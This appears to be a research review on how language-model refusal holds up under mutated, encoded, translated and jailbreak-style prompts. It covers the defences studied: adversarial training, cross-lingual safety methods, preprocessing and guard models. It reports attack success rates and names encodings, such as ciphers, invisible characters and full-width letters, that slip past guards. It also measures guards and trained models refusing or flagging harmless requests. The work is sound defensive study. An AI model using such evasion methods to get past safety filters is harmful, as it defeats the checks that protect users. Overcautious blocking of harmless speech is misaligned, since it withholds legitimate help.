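Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a one-attempt rate and an any-failure rate measure different quantities, and that comparing them is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. They found published comparisons that do this, including one between an attack with an 89% success rate and a rival with 31%, where the first could draw on 392 responses per request and the second had one.

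In another comparison, 17 jailbreak methods got about 50 attempts per request while the plain requests got one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts too, at a very high temperature, on Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model. The plain requests then succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 31% in the original single attempt and 88% for the best jailbreak. The judges weren't identical, so the comparison is loose, but most of that jailbreak's advantage may have come from having more attempts.

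Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on how many attempts each gets. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two methods on GPT-4.1 mini, and the one that did worse with a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. So the fair baseline for a mutation test with five wordings is five runs of the base prompt, which is what Zhou and colleagues used.

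### The judge's wording

The judge model's results also depend on the wording of its own prompt. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Zhou and colleagues used. The share of DeepSeek-V3's responses judged unsafe ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version, although the responses were the same each time. The study had no human labels to show which version was most accurate.

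Results for copyright requests changed by 39.6 points, while no other category changed by more than 5.4, so Zhou and colleagues' topics are among the steadier ones. They also used the same judging instructions for all five forms, so an overly strict judge would have raised the figures in every column, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Judge errors distort comparisons more when they vary between models or forms. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and a judge labels 80% of the responses correctly for both. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed failures for the first system and mostly false alarms for the second.

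Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared how much scoring methods and prompts affect unsafe rates. They ran the prompts from five safety benchmarks on 13 open models and scored the responses with each benchmark's method. Unsafe rates varied more when the scoring method changed (median standard deviation of 15.5 points) than when the prompts changed (9.9 points). The scoring method had the larger effect on 8 of the 13 models, but the researchers call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small. In the most extreme case, the unsafe rate for one benchmark's prompts was 97% with its own judge and about 12% with another benchmark's.

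A larger benchmark doesn't solve this. The margin of error on Gemini 2.5 Pro's base rate is about 3.6 points with 370 requests, and would be about 0.4 with 37,000. But the 7-point difference between its English and Chinese rates comes from the choice of form, and more requests would only make the estimate of that difference more precise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that the usual confidence intervals leave out error from the choice of prompt, judge and temperature.

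### What a credible report must state

Official guidance covers only part of this question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on automated benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting results can conflate different notions of performance. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, but its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), does not cover refusal testing.

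The studies above suggest that a report of a mutation test should state at least the following:

1. **The prompts.** How the researchers made each surface form, whether they fixed the wording before testing, and whether every model received the same text.
2. **The model settings.** The exact model version, system prompt, temperature and length limit, and how the researchers counted blocked or empty responses.
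3. **Intent preservation.** The share of prompts in each form that kept the original request, who checked, and the results without the prompts that failed.
4. **The judge.** Its version, full instructions and threshold for harm, with its rates of missed failures and false alarms for each model and form. One overall agreement figure can hide the kind of bias in Chouldechova and colleagues' example.
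5. **The rate for every form.** An average or any-failure count should come with these rates and the number of attempts behind it.
6. **Repeat-run noise.** The any-failure count for the base prompt alone, with as many runs as there are forms, on every model.
7. **Harmless prompts.** Refusal rates on matched harmless requests in the same forms.
8. **Uncertainty.** Paired comparisons of the same requests, the number of comparisons made and the correction applied.

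Researchers should also release the label for each response, as Zhou and colleagues did. With only published totals, readers can rarely convert a count of requests that failed in at least one form into an average, or work out which requests failed in more than one form. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because earlier studies' records were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

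## What makes refusal hold across wordings, and at what cost?

Developers can train a model to refuse in more wordings, or they can add a filter that catches harmful prompts and responses. Several training methods from 2026 greatly reduce compliance with harmful prompts, even in languages and mutations that the training left out, though nearly all the evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Filters often fail on encoded text and on less common languages. Both approaches can block harmless requests, and many of the studies that report a safer model don't measure how often this happens.

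### Training on an attacker's rewrites

The most direct remedy is to add mutated prompts to the safety training data. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) generates them with an attacker model that learned from SORRY-Bench's mutated prompts how to rewrite requests. A second model, the defender, receives the attacker's rewrites of 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests and is rewarded for refusing the harmful ones and answering the rest. The researchers alternate between training the two models, so the rewrites change as the defender improves. Some later rewrites combine mutations that SORRY-Bench applies separately, such as role play and translation into French.

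After this training, Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, complied with 19.8% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, down from 70.1%. WildJailbreak is a collection of requests in jailbreak-style wording. The training also helped against five automated attacks that were not used in it. The success rate of a computer-optimised suffix fell from 43.9% to 11.3%. The strongest attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, still succeeded 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0%.

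None of the main tests keeps a whole family of mutations out of training, so they don't show whether a model trained on persuasion, slang and ciphers would also refuse harmful requests in Tamil. SORRY-Bench can't answer this question for the trained defender, because the attacker learned from all of the benchmark's mutations.

Wen and colleagues also trained simpler versions of the defender. The table shows the share of prompts each version answered. The plain harmless prompts come from XSTest.

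| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful, jailbreak-style | Harmless, jailbreak-style | Harmless, plain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Trained without rewrites | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Attacker kept fixed | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker without special training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Training without rewrites produced a lower compliance rate than the full method, but the model refused half of the harmless prompts in jailbreak-style wording. It answered nearly all the harmless prompts in plain wording, so it had probably learned to treat elaborate wording as a sign of harm. In the three versions that used rewrites, the first two columns differ by 77 to 80 points. These versions therefore separate harmful from harmless jailbreak-style prompts about equally well, but the full method refuses fewer harmless requests.

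That advantage shrank on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, where the full method lowered the share of harmless prompts the model answered from 100% to 94.4% in jailbreak-style wording and from 93.6% to 88.8% in plain wording.

### Training in some languages, testing in others

If a model registers the harm in a Swahili request without acting on it, as some of the experiments on activations suggest, developers may not need safety data in every language. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, looked for the layer where a prompt's meaning affects the activations most and its language least. For each layer $l$, they computed one silhouette score for grouping prompts by meaning and another for grouping them by language, and chose the layer with the largest difference:

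$$l^* = \arg\max_l \left(S_l^{\text{meaning}} - S_l^{\text{language}}\right)$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 14 of 32. They trained a small classifier to recognize harmful requests from the activations at that layer, then trained the model to respond with the classifier's output as an extra input. Both steps used only English, Chinese and Korean.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses each model as its own teacher. The teacher copy receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example, with the English original and an instruction to reason in English. The student copy receives only the Bengali and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The method needs translated requests but no written answers. The training languages were English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali.

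Both groups tested ten languages, including Swahili, which neither used in training. The table gives failure rates, and its last column shows the lowest Swahili rate that any existing method reached in the same study.

| Method and model | Average, before → after | Swahili, before → after | Swahili, best existing method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LASA, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% → 2.8% | 52.0% → 12.0% | 22.0% |
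| LASA, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% → 4.1% | 71.0% → 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation, Llama-3-8B | 21.2% → 2.9% | 69.5% → 6.0% | 14.3% |
| Self-distillation, Qwen3-8B | 21.7% → 9.9% | 94.9% → 63.8% | 72.4% |

Refusal carries over to a language left out of training. But existing methods achieved much of the improvement on the Llama models, so the new methods added less there than the full before-and-after difference. A second version of self-distillation, in which the student learns from its own responses instead of the teacher's, lowered Llama's Swahili rate further, to 4.1%.

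Qwen3's 63.8% failure rate overstates how often it gave unsafe answers, because Qin and colleagues count unusable answers as failures. Unusable answers account for 57.1 points and unsafe ones for 6.7. The starting rate of 94.9% also includes unusable answers, so the drop to 63.8% doesn't show how much safer the model became. Yang and colleagues cite the same scoring procedure, so some of Qwen2.5's Swahili failures may also be unusable answers.

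Both methods depend on what the model can already do. Yang and colleagues' classifier recognized harmful Swahili requests more accurately in models that scored higher on a Swahili knowledge test. LASA's failure rate was 3% on prompts with emoji whose meaning was plain, but 11% when a reader had to work out the meaning. One existing method had a failure rate of 4% on those harder prompts. Self-distillation needs a model that is already safe in its strongest language.

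Neither method reduced general ability much. Self-distillation lowered Llama-3-8B's multilingual knowledge score from 48.2 to 46.6, while ordinary fine-tuning on written safe answers lowered it to 17.7. The main results of both papers cover harmful prompts and general ability, but not refusals of harmless requests.

Whether English data alone is enough seems to depend on the size of the model. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) retrained two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had removed. The training data covers 12 European languages and pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. The table shows average compliance in the six languages that the researchers class as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

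| Training data | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (refusal removed) | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is insufficient. The larger model's results fit this conclusion, since it still complied with 19.8% of prompts in Slovenian after English-only training. But the smaller model complied less after English-only training than after training on all 12 languages. The 12-language set was also twelve times as large as the English one, so its size may explain part of its success with the larger model.

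After English-only training, the smaller model had a low rate, but the share of its responses in the user's own language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe even though a Czech speaker may not be able to read it.

Refusal carried over best between related languages. After training only on Slovak, the smaller model complied with 4.6% of harmful prompts in Czech. After training only on Latvian, it complied with 23.9% in Czech and 35.0% in English.

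### Repairing a reasoning model

Latif and colleagues ran a better test of unfamiliar mutations. They tried to repair a reasoning model using only base prompts, after finding that reasoning before answering can make a model less safe. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-1.7B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%, though the 8-billion-parameter version's rate rose by less than two percentage points.

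One method repaired refusal in VibeThinker-3B with just 30 prompts, half of them harmless. It makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores their responses, and moves the model towards the changes that scored best. It also pulls the weights back towards their original values, which limits damage to other abilities. During training, a system prompt tells the model to refuse harmful requests, but the tests omit this prompt.

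Unsafe responses to 200 other prompts fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved one fewer mathematics problem out of 200. Claude Opus 4.8 scored responses in both training and this test, so the model may partly have learned to produce responses that this judge scores as safe. On SORRY-Bench, which uses a different judge, compliance fell further, from 38.5% to 19.0% on base prompts and from 58.8% to 23.4% on whichever mutation drew the most compliance.

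The repaired model can be compared with the three commercial models that Latif and colleagues put through the same mutations.

| Model | Base | Writing style | Persuasion | Encoding | Translation | Most effective mutation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VibeThinker-3B, repaired | 19.0% | 17.6% | 15.7% | 3.9% | 7.2% | Slang, 23.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 19.3% | 17.0% | 4.7% | 9.8% | Slang, 26.1% |
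| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 45.1% | 0.8% | 9.1% | Logical appeal, 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 23.6% | 47.9% | 0.8% | 7.1% | Logical appeal, 58.5% |

The repaired model is now weakest against writing-style mutations, and slang is the worst single mutation. The two Claude models still comply far more often under persuasion. The SORRY-Bench judge probably overcounts their failures, as it seemed to on base prompts, but overcounting alone is unlikely to explain a rise in compliance of 35 to 40 points for logical appeals.

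The paper gives the repaired model's mean over the twenty mutations as 14.3%, but the family averages imply 11.8%. Both are less than half of the original model's 29.0%. The two models may also have run under different settings, and Latif and colleagues trained only one repaired copy and did not adequately test it for over-refusal.

The low encoding rates may not reflect refusal. A model may fail to understand the cipher, or it may understand and give harmful help in ordinary English. In the second case, SORRY-Bench's decoding step turns the answer into gibberish, which the judge counts as a refusal.

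### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

A product can instead translate, decode or tidy a prompt before it reaches the model. This works well for known encodings, which a simple program can reverse exactly. According to *Unread or Unenforced?*, a 2025 system called DecipherGuard fixed much of guard models' weakness against encoded prompts by decoding them first. Preprocessing does less against persuasion, which has no code to reverse, although rewriting the prompt in a neutral tone removed most of the effect of emotional style.

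SmoothLLM, a 2023 method, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the success rate of computer-optimised suffixes from 43.9% to 20.0%. These suffixes depend on exact characters, so small changes can break them. But the success rate of AutoDAN, which writes fluent prompts that survive such changes, rose from 47.8% to 62.2%.

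These steps also add delay. The model can't start until a translation is finished, and SmoothLLM has to generate several responses for each prompt. A guard model can check a prompt while the main model works on it, so the check adds less delay. A guard that checks responses has to hold text back until it has processed enough to classify it.

Translation can also lose meaning. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested a system that translated everyday writing tasks into English and translated the responses back. In low-resource languages, this made the smaller Llama model's responses more fluent and correct than those it wrote directly, but it did little for the larger model. A judge model rated the quality of the language, so the test doesn't show whether details were lost. A single detail can determine whether a prompt is harmful, and a mistranslation like the one in MultiJail's hot-wiring prompt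 would leave a guard with nothing to block.

### Guards that can't read and guards that don't act

A guard can let an encoded request through because it never recovered the harmful content, or because it recovered the content and still labelled the prompt safe. In the first case, more training on which prompts to block won't help, because the guard can't base its decision on content it hasn't recovered. It needs a decoder in front of it, or training to read the encoding. In the second case, the guard has already recovered the content, so more training on which prompts to block could fix the problem.

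*Unread or Unenforced?* tries to determine whether Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard fail to detect harm in encoded prompts or detect it without flagging it, using 19 encodings of the JailbreakBench prompts. The researchers trained a probe on each guard's activations for the plain prompts, then applied it unchanged to the encoded versions. If the probe detects harm in a prompt that the guard labels "safe", the guard's activations represented the harm but the guard didn't flag it.

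The probe can score well without detecting any harm, because harmful and harmless prompts differ in length and encoding preserves the difference. Its readings passed an ordinary significance test for 17 encodings on Llama Guard and 12 on WildGuard. Only three and four remained, respectively, after controls for length, for encodings that the guard's base model can't decode, and for recognition of individual prompts. In the largest apparent failure, Llama Guard seemed to recognize harm in 77 of 100 prompts in a Caesar cipher but blocked none. The controls ruled this result out because the base model can't decode that cipher.

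The clearest remaining failure involves invisible characters between the letters of a prompt. In about 8 cases out of 100, a probe of Llama Guard's internal representations detected the harm, but the guard let the prompt through. The same happened with WildGuard in about 7 cases out of 100. The researchers didn't test whether the guards could use what the probe detected when deciding whether to block a prompt.

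Both guards let nearly every ciphered prompt through. The researchers list the reason as unmeasured, because a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the guard extracted nothing from the prompt. For a known cipher, the fix may not depend on the reason, since decoding the prompt produces text that the guard can classify normally. The reason matters more for encodings that nobody has anticipated.

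Results for one guard are also a poor guide to results for another. When 100 harmful prompts were written in full-width letters, the wide Latin letters found in East Asian text, Llama Guard blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none.

A guard is usually smaller and faster than the model it protects, which limits what it can catch. *Unread or Unenforced?* cites a 2026 proof by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter much faster than the model can separate every attack from every harmless prompt. Fairoze and colleagues also wrote prompts that the model could decipher but the filter couldn't, and these got past four production systems and 14 open guards. Filters do better against ordinary attacks. Xin and colleagues (2026), also cited in the paper, found that when filters checked both prompts and responses, at least one filter caught nearly every jailbreak they tried.

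### Whose harmless speech gets blocked

Guards also block harmless prompts. WildGuard blocked 45 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts in plain text, and the two guards' rates differed by 22 points. Those prompts cover the same topics as the harmful ones, so the rate for everyday questions should be lower. In an encoding that stacks accent marks on letters, WildGuard blocked only 25 of 100 harmful prompts, fewer than the 45 harmless ones it blocked in plain text.

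Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that systems which rely on surface wording silence some people and fail to protect others. They tested five open systems in eleven languages on sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless sentences look like hate speech, as when someone quotes an insult to condemn it. The harmful ones express contempt for a group without slurs or swearing. In each cell below, the first number is the share of harmless sentences flagged, and the second is the share of harmful ones missed.

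| Language | Keyword list | Qwen3Guard (8B) | PolyGuard (7B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 53% / 61% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Spanish | 37% / 63% | 31% / 9% | 64% / 4% |
| Polish | 14% / 85% | 31% / 19% | 64% / 3% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% / 100% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

All three systems flag the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi, but they also miss the most hate there. If the study had counted only false alarms, they would have seemed to treat Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard flags more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it misses more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

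A larger guard doesn't necessarily help the worst-served speakers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard missed less hate in English than the 0.6-billion-parameter version (9% instead of 15%) but more in Arabic (63% instead of 50%). Qwen3Guard's miss rates differ by 68 points between its best and worst languages, which is more than chance can explain. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the true error rate were 10% in every language, a test of ten languages with 100 sentences in each would typically show a gap of about 9 points.

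These figures are not error rates for chatbot products, because the researchers tested no deployed system and the guards are meant to classify requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds moderation software. But the study shows why adjusting a guard's sensitivity is a poor remedy. If a guard can't tell harmless Arabic from harmful Arabic, making it stricter blocks more ordinary speech, and making it more lenient lets through more abuse aimed at the same speakers.
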